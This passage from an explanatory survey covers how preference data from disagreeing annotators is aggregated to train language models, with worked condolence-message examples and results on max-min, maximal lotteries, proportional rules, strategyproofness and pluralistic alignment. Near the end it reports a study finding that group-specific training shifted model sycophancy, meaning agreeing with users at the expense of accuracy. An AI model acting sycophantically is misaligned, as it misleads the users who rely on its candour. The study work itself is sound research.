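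Their remedy is to use everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common. All the reward models share a layer that extracts features from the text, and each group has its own weights on those features. The researchers tested this on film reviews, where both groups valued conciseness, and on maths problems, where both valued correct answers but the minority also wanted long explanations. Sharing the layer raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687 on film reviews with a 1% minority, and from 0.137 to 0.288 on maths problems with a 5% minority. When the minority reached 15% on maths problems, the original method scored higher, at 0.317 against 0.277. A model trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences scored 0.415.

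Formulas generated all of these preferences, and the largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters. Sharing information seems useful when a group is very small and has something in common with the others. If its members differ in ways the shared features miss, the method would assign them other people's preferences.

### Who counts as a group?

Max-min ignores the size of a group, so its choice depends on which groups the developer recognises. If the developer merges the 30% and the 10% into one group that wants faith mentioned, their average utilities are 0 for x, 0.55 for y and 0.475 for z. The lowest group utility is now 0.55 with y and 0.4 with z, so the rule picks y, and the people it was protecting no longer count as a separate group.

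Splitting a group can change the result too. Suppose 5% of all annotators, who belong to the secular majority, had religion pressed on them at a funeral, and their utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.2 and 0. If they are treated as a separate group, z's lowest group utility falls to 0 and y becomes the best single response. A model that could vary its answers would raise the lowest group utility further by sending x 29% of the time and z 71% of the time. It would never send y, even though y has the highest average utility.

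Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from people's choices, while Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows the groups. An algorithm can find different groups depending on how many it looks for, and the average for a demographic group can hide members who are much worse off. Treating each person as a group would avoid both problems, but it would let one person with extreme or badly measured preferences determine the result.

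Max-min also compares utility levels between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores do not provide comparable levels. Adding 0.5 to all the scores of the 10% would leave every prediction about them unchanged, but it would change the best single response under max-min from z to y. A developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group before the rule's result is meaningful.

Even with well-chosen groups and a common scale, max-min can impose large losses on everyone outside the worst-off group. Moving from y to z raises the utility of the 10% by 0.3, while the 60% lose 0.4 and the 30% lose 0.2. That trade might be right if 0.1 stands for serious distress, but it is much harder to defend if 0.1 stands for mild annoyance.

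### Choosing what no majority would replace

A maximal lottery needs no utilities. A lottery gives each response a probability of being sent. It is maximal if, when one response is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least 50% of people prefer the response drawn from it. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, which is why x wins in the condolence example.

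When majorities form a cycle, the rule spreads probability across several responses. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, the rule picks each response with probability one third. If a developer always chose one of the three instead, a majority would prefer another.

Halpern and colleagues describe how Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict how many people would prefer one response to a prompt over another. The language model then plays a game against versions of itself. It earns a reward when its response is likely to win, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point, as in standard training. The game ends in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Without the penalty, and with a fixed list of responses, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

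The method is appealing because no majority would want to replace its result. Removing z neither helps nor hurts x, and exact copies of a response do not affect the result, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. The method also has a strong guarantee on worst-case welfare loss.

But a 51% majority can determine the outcome alone. In the condolence example, x leaves 40% of people with a utility of 0, although y would have given a higher average utility. Anyone who objects to majority rule for this reason will also object to maximal lotteries, which differ from it only when majorities conflict.

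They can also lower an option's probability when its support rises. In the cycle above, suppose support for A over B rises from 60% to 70% and nothing else changes. A's probability falls from 33% to 25%, and C's rises to 50%, because B, which beats C, now loses to A by a wider margin.

### Giving each view its share

Under random dictatorship, the model picks an annotator at random each time it answers and gives that person's favourite response. Each response then appears in proportion to the share of annotators who rank it first. A small change in opinion changes the model only slightly, and every group gets some of what it wants.

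Despite its name, random dictatorship gives nobody lasting power. Its weakness is that it ignores second choices. Response y suits 90% of people fairly well, yet the model sends it only 30% of the time. A grieving user who wants practical help with some mention of faith gets a purely secular message 60% of the time.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, look for an approximation of this proportional result that a developer can calculate from pairwise totals, which do not reveal first choices. They want to avoid a flaw that Nash learning without a penalty shares with standard training. Even when people split 51 to 49, the model always gives the majority's response, and if a few people change their minds, it always gives the other one.

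They propose two conditions for a response that a share w of the population ranks first:

- Population-proportional alignment: the model sends the response with probability at least α × w, where α is above zero. If α is 1, every view gets exactly its share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, the people who rank the response first cannot raise its probability above γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ is above zero and the two constants add up to 1. A group can therefore guarantee its favourite only if it is the whole population.

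Random dictatorship meets both conditions perfectly, while the Borda rule and maximal lotteries can fail both. Kim and colleagues' own rule starts with the lowest support each response receives in any contest. Everyone who ranks a response first supports it in all its contests, so this number is an upper limit on its share of first choices. In the condolence example, the limits are 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.1 for z. Dividing each by their total of 1.1 gives probabilities of 55%, 36% and 9%, close to the true shares.

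The first condition reserves some probability for every response that anyone ranks first, so no rule can satisfy it and also always send a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, here called s, and multiply each limit by exp(s × limit) before the division. With s at 10, the model sends x about 92% of the time.

They tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on three tasks. One task used simulated opinions about colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 judged responses for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table shows results with s at 0. The win rate is the average chance that people prefer the method's choice to a random film or, for the language model, to the original model's answer. The last column gives the measured α, the probability of the most underrepresented view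 divided by its share.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Standard training | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional rule | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional rule | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional rule | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional rule | 84% | 0.50 |

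On the film data, the rule lost 18 points of win rate, but every film that anyone ranked first got at least about half its share. The language model results are weaker. On colours, the most underrepresented view still got only 9% of its share, and on expertise the rule barely differed from DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the weak effect on the last two tasks to errors in how GPT-4.1 classified the answers.

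The rule is also sensitive to near-copies, a weakness the paper does not test. If the developer adds a near-copy of y and annotators split evenly between the two, each has a limit of 0.4. Together they get 53% of the probability, compared with 36% for y alone, although the share of people who rank either one first is still only 30%.

### Limiting harm to anyone

The rules so far either maximise one quantity or divide the outcome. A developer might prefer to maximise average welfare while guaranteeing that nobody does too badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate the best model that meets such guarantees.

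They consider choices between two responses and describe each response by numerical features. The impact vector of a model is

ψ = average over choices of d × (p − ½)

where d is the difference in features between the first and second response, and p is the probability that the model picks the first. The vector records how much more of each feature people get than they would if the model chose at random. Each person has a weight for every feature. Multiplying the weights by the entries in the vector and adding up the results gives that person's welfare.

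Suppose a model chooses equally often between messages that differ by one unit of religious content and messages that differ by one unit of practical help. For 80% of people, religious content has a weight of −1 and practical help a weight of 1. For the other 20%, the weights are 2 and 1. Average welfare is highest if the model always picks the less religious message and the more practical one. Its impact is then −0.25 on religion and +0.25 on practical help, which gives the majority a welfare of 0.5 and the minority −0.25. The minority would be better off if the model chose by coin toss, which would give them a welfare of 0.

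Suppose the developer requires everyone's welfare to be at least 0. The best model still always picks the more practical message, but it picks the more religious one 25% of the time. The majority's welfare falls to 0.375, the minority's rises to 0, and the average falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

This calculation stays simple with many people and features, because the possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides and each floor cuts off part of it. A floor provably works like extra weight for the people it protects. In the example, it doubles the minority's weight from 0.2 to 0.4, where the two sides balance on religious content. Raising the floor as far as possible for everyone produces max-min, so a developer can choose any point between the two rules. Floors can also apply to groups, using their members' average preferences, but then the result again depends on how the developer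 draws the groups.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the choices of 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset. They reduced the responses to 15 features and estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. Maximising average welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have, as did standard training and random dictatorship. Adding a floor kept everyone at or above it but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted sharply with the rest.

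Those few people's estimated preferences are worth checking before a developer accepts that trade-off. The estimated weights predicted 74.5% of the choices that the researchers had held back from each person's data, so some apparent conflicts may be estimation errors. A floor of 0 would also be very restrictive if two people had exactly opposite preferences, because the model could then do no better than a coin toss for either of them. Setting the floor slightly below 0, or applying it to groups instead of individuals, avoids giving every annotator a near-veto. The researchers calculated these results from the estimated preferences, without training a language model.

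### Who can gain by misreporting?

All the rules above rely on annotators answering honestly. An and Du argue that once annotators understand how a rule works, collecting data becomes a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to give people a reason to be honest. The developer has to choose payments, samples and an aggregation rule that still work when people try to steer the outcome.

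Under a weighted sum, people can gain by exaggerating. If the 10% claimed a utility of 4 for z and 0 for the others, z would beat y by 0.79 to 0.69. Capping utilities at 1 would prevent this, but the 60% could then claim a utility of 0 for y and z. That would make x win, raising their utility from 0.8 to 1 and lowering the average from 0.70 to 0.60.

Under max-min, people can gain by appearing worse off than they are, so a majority can exploit a rule meant to protect a minority. If the 60% claimed that z gives them nothing, z's lowest utility would fall to 0, and the best single response under the rule would be y. The majority's true utility would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, while that of the 10% would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

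Annotators who only compare responses can't state a utility, but they can exaggerate a preference by always choosing the same way, because a reward model treats consistent choices as a strong preference and mixed choices as a weak one. A training method is strategyproof if honesty is always each annotator's best policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that neither max-min training nor an existing method for maximising average welfare is strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the welfare that the average-welfare method would otherwise achieve. In the paper's example, one annotator disagrees with everyone else and claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

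Random dictatorship is strategyproof. An annotator's report matters only when the model picks that annotator, and then a truthful report gives them the best result. In the condolence example, nobody can gain by misreporting under a maximal lottery either, because the 60% already get their favourite and the others cannot outvote them. In other cases, annotators can manipulate a maximal lottery.

Kim and colleagues' rule limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences, but does not entirely remove the incentive to misreport. A group with share w cannot raise that probability above (1 + w)/2, and the limit is often much tighter. If the 10% pretended to prefer x to y, z's probability would rise only from 9.1% to 10%, and they would get y less often, leaving them slightly worse off. In the film experiment, misreporting by one group raised its favourite's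 probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with s at 1.

### What does honesty cost?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, every strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They draw on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that voters cannot manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

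Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite response of a randomly chosen annotator, can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while an eleventh response is worth 0.99 to everybody. Random dictatorship never picks the eleventh response because it is nobody's favourite, so average welfare is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

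Real disagreements are usually less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to calculate how much lower average welfare would be under random dictatorship than under the best possible model. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to a typical split of 80 to 20.

| Choices about | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
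|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, which is also where they have most reason to misreport. The food data came from only 19 people, and the estimated preferences for the last dataset predicted just 60% of the choices held back for testing, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages. But random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly between people than standard training or maximising the average did when choices were nearly deterministic.

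Standard training can come close to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a model chooses between two responses with exactly the probabilities that the reward model predicts, everyone's welfare is the same as if the model had picked a random annotator for each question and copied that person's choice. The result requires the same mix of questions in training and use. If annotators also choose consistently, they do best by answering honestly. But developers usually train the language model to favour high-scoring responses much more strongly than those probabilities would, as with β at 0.1 in the earlier examples. The equivalence then fails, and annotators can again gain by exaggerating.

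As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest estimating how much weight each annotator gives to every feature, then using the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five annotators give religious content weights of −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the last one exaggerates and reports 100, the average jumps from −0.06 to 19.8, but the median stays at 0.2. Their full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by judging each possible model on the lowest welfare consistent with the data.

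Under further assumptions, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. One assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently. That is doubtful for a short condolence message, where every sentence about prayer takes space from practical advice. A median also gives no extra influence to people who care intensely, since the method cannot distinguish them from people who exaggerate.

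## What can pairwise comparisons not reveal about a population?

Weighted sums and max-min depend on how strongly people feel, while random dictatorship, which copies a randomly chosen annotator's favourite, depends on everyone's first choice. A standard preference dataset records neither. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because populations with very different preferences can produce identical comparison totals.

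### Strength of preference

Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. A third of them prefer a condolence message that mentions faith by 4 units, and the other two thirds prefer a secular message by about 1.05 units. The first group chooses the message with faith 98.2% of the time, and the second group chooses it 25.9% of the time. Overall support for it is

1/3 × 98.2% + 2/3 × 25.9% = 50%

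The vote is tied, but average utility is not. The message with faith leads by 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 1.05, or about 0.63 units. Two other populations would produce the same vote:

| Population | Votes for the message with faith | Its lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 prefer it by 4, 2/3 prefer the secular one by 1.05 | 50% | +0.63 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 0 |
| 1/3 prefer the secular one by 4, 2/3 prefer this one by 1.05 | 50% | −0.63 |

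No aggregation rule can choose correctly for both the first and the last population, because both produce the same data. Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares reliably identify the response with the higher average utility only if the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the gap in utility. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. The first unit of utility raises the chance from 50% to 73%, but the fourth raises it only from 95% to 98%, so strengthening an already strong preference adds little to the vote share.

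### Indifference and polarisation

A 60 to 40 split between the secular message x and the mixed message y could come from at least three kinds of population. In the first, 60% of people always choose x and 40% always choose y. In the second, everyone leans slightly towards x and picks it 60% of the time. In the third, 20% always choose x, while the other 80% have no preference and pick at random when they have to choose.

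A stable split gives a developer reason to offer different people different answers, a weak shared preference is a reason to average out the noise, and widespread indifference suggests asking a better question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices cannot distinguish these populations. If two populations produce the same vote, any test based only on those choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. With a 60 to 40 vote, the share of people without a preference could be anything from 0% to 80%.

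The proof assumes that indifferent people choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response or the one shown first, pairwise comparisons don't reliably reveal even which response more people prefer.

The ambiguity matters most under rules that favour even outcomes, such as Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to determine which of two responses ranks higher under such a rule, even in simple models where each person's utility depends on a few known features.

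### First choices

Kim and colleagues give an example in which everyone has a complete ranking and always follows it, so neither noise nor strength of feeling is involved:

| Population | Rankings | First choices for a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 rank them abc, 1/3 bac, 1/3 cab | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two | 2/3 rank them abc, 1/3 cba | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer a to c, and two thirds prefer b to c. Random dictatorship would choose b a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. A method that receives only the pairwise totals must treat the two populations alike, so it cannot implement random dictatorship.

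The totals still limit the possible shares, since at most two thirds of people can rank a first, and at most one third each can rank b and c first. Kim and colleagues' proportional rule divides each limit by the sum of all three, so it chooses a 50% of the time and b and c 25% each. In either population, every group gets at least three quarters of its proportional share, although in the second population the rule still chooses b 25% of the time when it is nobody's favourite.

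The guarantee can be much weaker with more responses. Suppose there are ten and every pair splits evenly. Half the population might rank one response first while the other half ranks it last, but the pairwise totals don't show which response it is. The safest policy is to send each response 10% of the time, which gives the half with that favorite a fifth of its 50% share. With M responses, no method based on pairwise totals can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

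### How much welfare can a developer lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost when the data omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. A training method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the highest average utility any permitted model could provide to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

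Their analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person with utilities u(a) and u(b) chooses a over b with probability σ(κ × (u(a) − u(b))). The number κ, which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently people choose the response they like more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which already stands for the training penalty.) Their central quantity is

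D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. Maximal lotteries, which choose a mix of responses that no majority would replace, achieve exactly D. Standard training without a penalty has a distortion greater than D but at most D². When κ is large, that distortion is at least about κ, which is twice the best possible value.

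| How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | κ | Maximal lotteries | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues use the 99% row as their practical example. A distortion of 2.34 guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

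The guarantee weakens as annotators become more consistent, because people make more mistakes when their preferences are weak, and those mistakes carry information about preference strength. In the condolence example with utilities, 60% of people prefer x to y, but only by 0.2, while three quarters of the rest prefer y by 0.7. If everyone always follows their ranking, x wins by 60 to 40. If they choose with κ at 4.6, many of those who slightly prefer x pick y by chance, and y wins by 52 to 48. A maximal lottery would then send y, which has the higher average utility.

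This also shows how much depends on κ being the same for everyone. Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite preferences of equal strength, but one hurries and chooses its favourite 70% of the time, while the other is careful and does so 90% of the time. The careful group's favourite then gets 60% of the vote. Under the model, the hurried group's mistakes would count as evidence that its members care less.

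### Where the worst cases come from

The proof that no method can beat D uses a small group with one strong preference. With κ at 4.6, suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The remaining 81% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair splits 50 to 50. Response a has an average utility of 0.19, while each of the others has 0.08, but the comparison totals are the same for all of them. With many responses, a developer would almost certainly pick one of the others and lose more than half of the average utility that a would give.

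Collecting several comparisons from each person does not help if the method just adds them up. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both have this property.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model creates a further problem for standard training. Suppose that, with κ still at 4.6, people have these utilities:

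| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response a has a higher average utility than b (0.19 versus 0.04) and would win 69% of their direct comparisons. But if nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve c, the reward model scores b above a, because b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.4% of the time. If the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty stops it from learning to, the trained model produces b, which provides about a fifth of the utility that a would.

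Gölz and colleagues prove that in such cases the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with κ. The distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Maximal-lottery training keeps the guarantee D for any starting model and penalty, because it tests the model against every alternative that the penalty permits, including the best one.

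The example depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the model can produce. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' responses could have this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard training performs when the compared responses come from the model being trained. The negative verdict is also contested, since Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

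### Asking the same person again

A developer can learn more by linking answers from the same annotator. The simplest version repeats a comparison. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by scoring a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, then taking the variance between people's long-run averages. The result is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if the population is evenly split between people who never change their answer. They prove that

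persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two different people disagree − rate at which one person contradicts themselves)

For a 60 to 40 split, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. The three populations described earlier would give these results:

| Population | Contradict themselves | Persistent disagreement | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable split | 0% | 0.96 | 0% |
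| Weak shared preference | 48% | 0 | 0% |
| 80% indifferent | 40% | 0.16 | 80% |

Repeating a comparison clearly identifies the stable split but barely separates the other two populations, while a "no preference" button identifies only the indifferent one. A developer needs both methods to measure the direction of the vote, persistent disagreement and indifference. Repetition will overstate persistent disagreement if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. The button measures indifference only if people press it because they have no preference, and not to finish sooner.

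Classifying the disagreement over a single pair of responses with high confidence takes many answers. By the paper's formulas, 95% confidence requires about 61,000 ordinary answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the button, assuming the true values are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. These are conservative guarantees, and the researchers' simulations used only 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each other kind. But the simulated annotators followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so real ones may be harder to classify. Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of comparisons, which is sensible because a repeated question costs as much as a new one and adds little information about the majority if people are consistent.

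Asking each person to make two different comparisons can reveal more than asking them to repeat one. In the example where 19% of people strongly want response a, every pair splits evenly. But if each person compares a with two other responses, 31% choose a both times, compared with 25% if the choices were independent coin tosses. This shows that a is divisive, but not which side feels strongly, because the figure would also be 31% if 19% strongly disliked a and everyone else slightly preferred it. A third comparison from each person would distinguish these cases.

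Stronger assumptions can replace the third comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies that assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person identify the full distribution of those weights, and a developer can then apply any welfare function. This result does not apply if people's preferences depend on something the features leave out.

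### Identifiers and group labels

Linking each annotator's answers requires an identifier, which is easy to store but creates a privacy risk. A long series of choices about prayer, illness or abortion can reveal beliefs that a person never stated, and a demographic profile might identify someone from a small group, such as one of the five Hindus in PRISM. A random code protects people better than a name, and a developer who only wants to know how often people contradict themselves can delete the codes after calculating that rate.

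Group labels reveal less about each person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a model whose answers can depend on the user's groups. With one comparison per annotator, their method approaches the distortion guarantee D within every listed group at once, even when groups overlap. Halving a group's size about doubles the pool of annotators required for the same accuracy.

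If the group labels are unrelated to people's preferences, the worst-case distortion is still D. If members of a group share a favourite response and the penalty allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, where 1 means no loss. The model must also know each user's groups when it answers, so users as well as annotators lose some privacy.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups, some based on age or coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a single maximal lottery for everyone. Serving a coffee at random, which uses no preference data, gave 1.12 and so served that group better than the single lottery did.

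In this test, the simulated annotators always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes D infinite. The measured losses were still small, which suggests that ordinary populations can be far from the worst case. But four coffees differ much less than answers about religion or politics might, and every method had to stay fairly close to random choice, which limited how badly it could do. The researchers also chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data.

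### Asking for the best of three

If annotators see a, b and c together and pick the best, their answers distinguish Kim and colleagues' two populations. In the first, each response gets a third of the choices, while in the second, nobody picks b. A developer could then use random dictatorship among those three responses. The Community Alignment dataset already contains such choices, each made among four responses.

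Halpern and colleagues report a more general result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. In a model where each person has hidden utilities, questions with three options reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences, given suitable assumptions about its structure. These questions need no identifier, because each answer already relates three responses. However, annotators have to read 50% more text than for a pair, and someone who skims may pick the first acceptable answer. The response a person picks from three may also not be their favourite among all the responses a model could give.

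### Ratings and response times

Ratings such as PRISM's 1-to-100 scores record strength directly. If the numbers mean the same thing for everyone, their average identifies average utility, with no need for a theory of how people make mistakes. That condition is difficult to check. Suppose three annotators rate two messages:

| | Message x | Message y |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90 | 30 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | 50 | 70 |
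| Average rating | 63 | 57 |

Message x has the higher average rating. The first annotator may care three times as much as the others, or may use more of the scale. A developer could stretch each person's ratings so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, but y would then win by 0.67 to 0.33. With only two messages, this adjustment turns the ratings back into votes and removes the information about strength of preference that the developer wanted. When each person rates more messages, it keeps some of that information but still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake.

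Ratings are also noisy, as inconsistent ratings in PRISM show, and people who understand the rule can exaggerate theirs. If some annotators rated the same few responses, a developer could more easily detect differences in how they use the scale. Even then, a message that two people both rate at 20 might hurt one of them much more than the other.

The time an annotator takes to choose can provide information about how strongly they prefer a response, without an extra question. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique and colleagues on this method, which relies on the idea that people decide quickly when one response seems much better and slowly when the two seem close. Software can easily record the time, but annotators may not realise that it reveals anything about them, so developers should ask for their consent.

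Response times are even harder to compare between people than ratings. Someone who reads in a second language, or who answers the phone halfway through, would choose slowly and so look indifferent. A developer can compare the time each choice takes with that person's usual time and adjust for the length of the text. This helps show which choices matter most to that person, but not whether they matter more to that person than to someone else.

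## Can a model preserve disagreement, and how would anyone check?

A developer who knows that people disagree doesn't have to train a model to give everyone the same winning answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three other aims:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer, either side by side or combined in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
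- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a specified value, culture or point of view and answers faithfully from it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The table applies each aim to the grief prompt, using the secular message x, the mixed message y and the religious message z.

| Aim | What the grieving user receives |
|---|---|
| Overton | A message about sleep, friends and counselling, which adds that some mourners find comfort in prayer and others prefer to leave religion out |
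| Steerable | x if the user has asked for no religion, z if the user has described a strong faith |
| Distributional | x in 60% of conversations, y in 30% and z in 10%, whoever is asking |

None of the three models avoids the original choice. The Overton reply is very close to y, which 60% of annotators like less than x. The steerable model has no instruction to follow because the user did not mention religion. It can ask, but otherwise it needs a default, and setting one means combining preferences again. The distributional model behaves like random dictatorship and would send devout messages to some atheists. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional approach for modelling a population's views, for example when piloting a survey, rather than for giving advice.

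They also reported early evidence that standard preference training reduces distributional pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) offers a partly reassuring explanation. Trained models drop irrelevant and unhelpful content. They also write longer answers, which often combine what the original model would have spread over several attempts, so each answer contains some of the variety lost between answers.

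### A separate model for each group

One way to build a steerable model is to sort people into groups and train a version for each. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They rewrote OpinionQA's survey questions as chat messages. For each question, they paired a reply arguing for the group's most common answer with one arguing for a different answer. They used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on each group's pairs.

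On new questions, every group's model matched that group's most common answers more often than before. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened in all five categories, although chance could explain the result for education and income. The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled. Women gained about three times as much as men and overtook them. Groups were served unequally even though those within each category had supplied equal amounts of data.

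The models learned something specific to their groups but were still far from representing them faithfully. When the groups' most common answers differed, a model chose its own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29%, and another group's 28% of the time.

Training also changed the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or candour. The changes differed between groups, even though the test questions contained no clues to anyone's identity. Some measures rose while others fell, so averaging them would have hidden most of the effect.

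This method can also erase minority views within each group. If 45% of never-married people choose one answer, 30% a second and 25% a third, every training pair favours the first. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within groups.

### An ensemble that matches the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid groups altogether. They train several reward models and give each a share of the vote. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the vote among the reward models splits as the annotators did. Its error is

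average over pairs of (share of the ensemble's vote for a − share of annotators who prefer a)²

For the condolence messages, one reward model for each of the three groups of annotators, with votes of 60%, 30% and 10%, has an error of zero. But so does a quite different ensemble:

| Ranking | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 60% | 50% |
| x, z, y | 0% | 10% |
| y, z, x | 30% | 40% |
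| z, y, x | 10% | 0% |

In both ensembles, 60% of the reward models rank x above y, 60% rank x above z, and 90% rank y above z. But no reward model in the second ensemble ranks the religious message first, as 10% of annotators do. The researchers acknowledge that we can't tell which ensemble is right from pairwise totals, because the totals don't include annotators' first choices.

A small ensemble can be accurate even for a large population. If a developer copied the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 annotators must therefore have an error of 0.01 or less, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't give the developer a way to find a good ensemble, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is computationally hard even for a single prompt.

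They therefore build the ensemble one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, not on the majority label.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote from the annotators' share. If 60% preferred x to y and the first model votes for x, the remainder is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4.
3. Train the next reward model on these remainders. A negative one pushes it towards y.
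4. Adjust all the voting shares to minimise the error, then repeat from the second step.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models often had lower error on new prompts than the best possible single reward model that gives its whole vote on each pair to one response. Adding more than about six models helped little. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60 to 40 split through the gap between its scores. One dataset's "annotators" were reward models, and the researchers did not train language models on the results. The method also needs several judgments of the same pair, which many datasets lack.

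An ensemble could serve any of the three aims. If a developer trains one language model for each reward model, the system can show every model's answer, pick the one that fits a user's stated preference, or draw one at random, weighted by the voting shares.

### A few numbers per person

Individual reward models can represent differences that groups hide, but one person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a whole model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, share most of the work between people. They learn a small set of basis functions, each of which gives every response a score. A person's reward is a weighted sum of those scores:

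reward for person i = wᵢ₁ × (first basis score) + wᵢ₂ × (second basis score) + …

Suppose there are two basis functions, one for practical help and one for religious comfort. Message x scores 0.9 and 0, y scores 0.7 and 0.5, and z scores 0.2 and 1. Different weights then reproduce all three groups' rankings:

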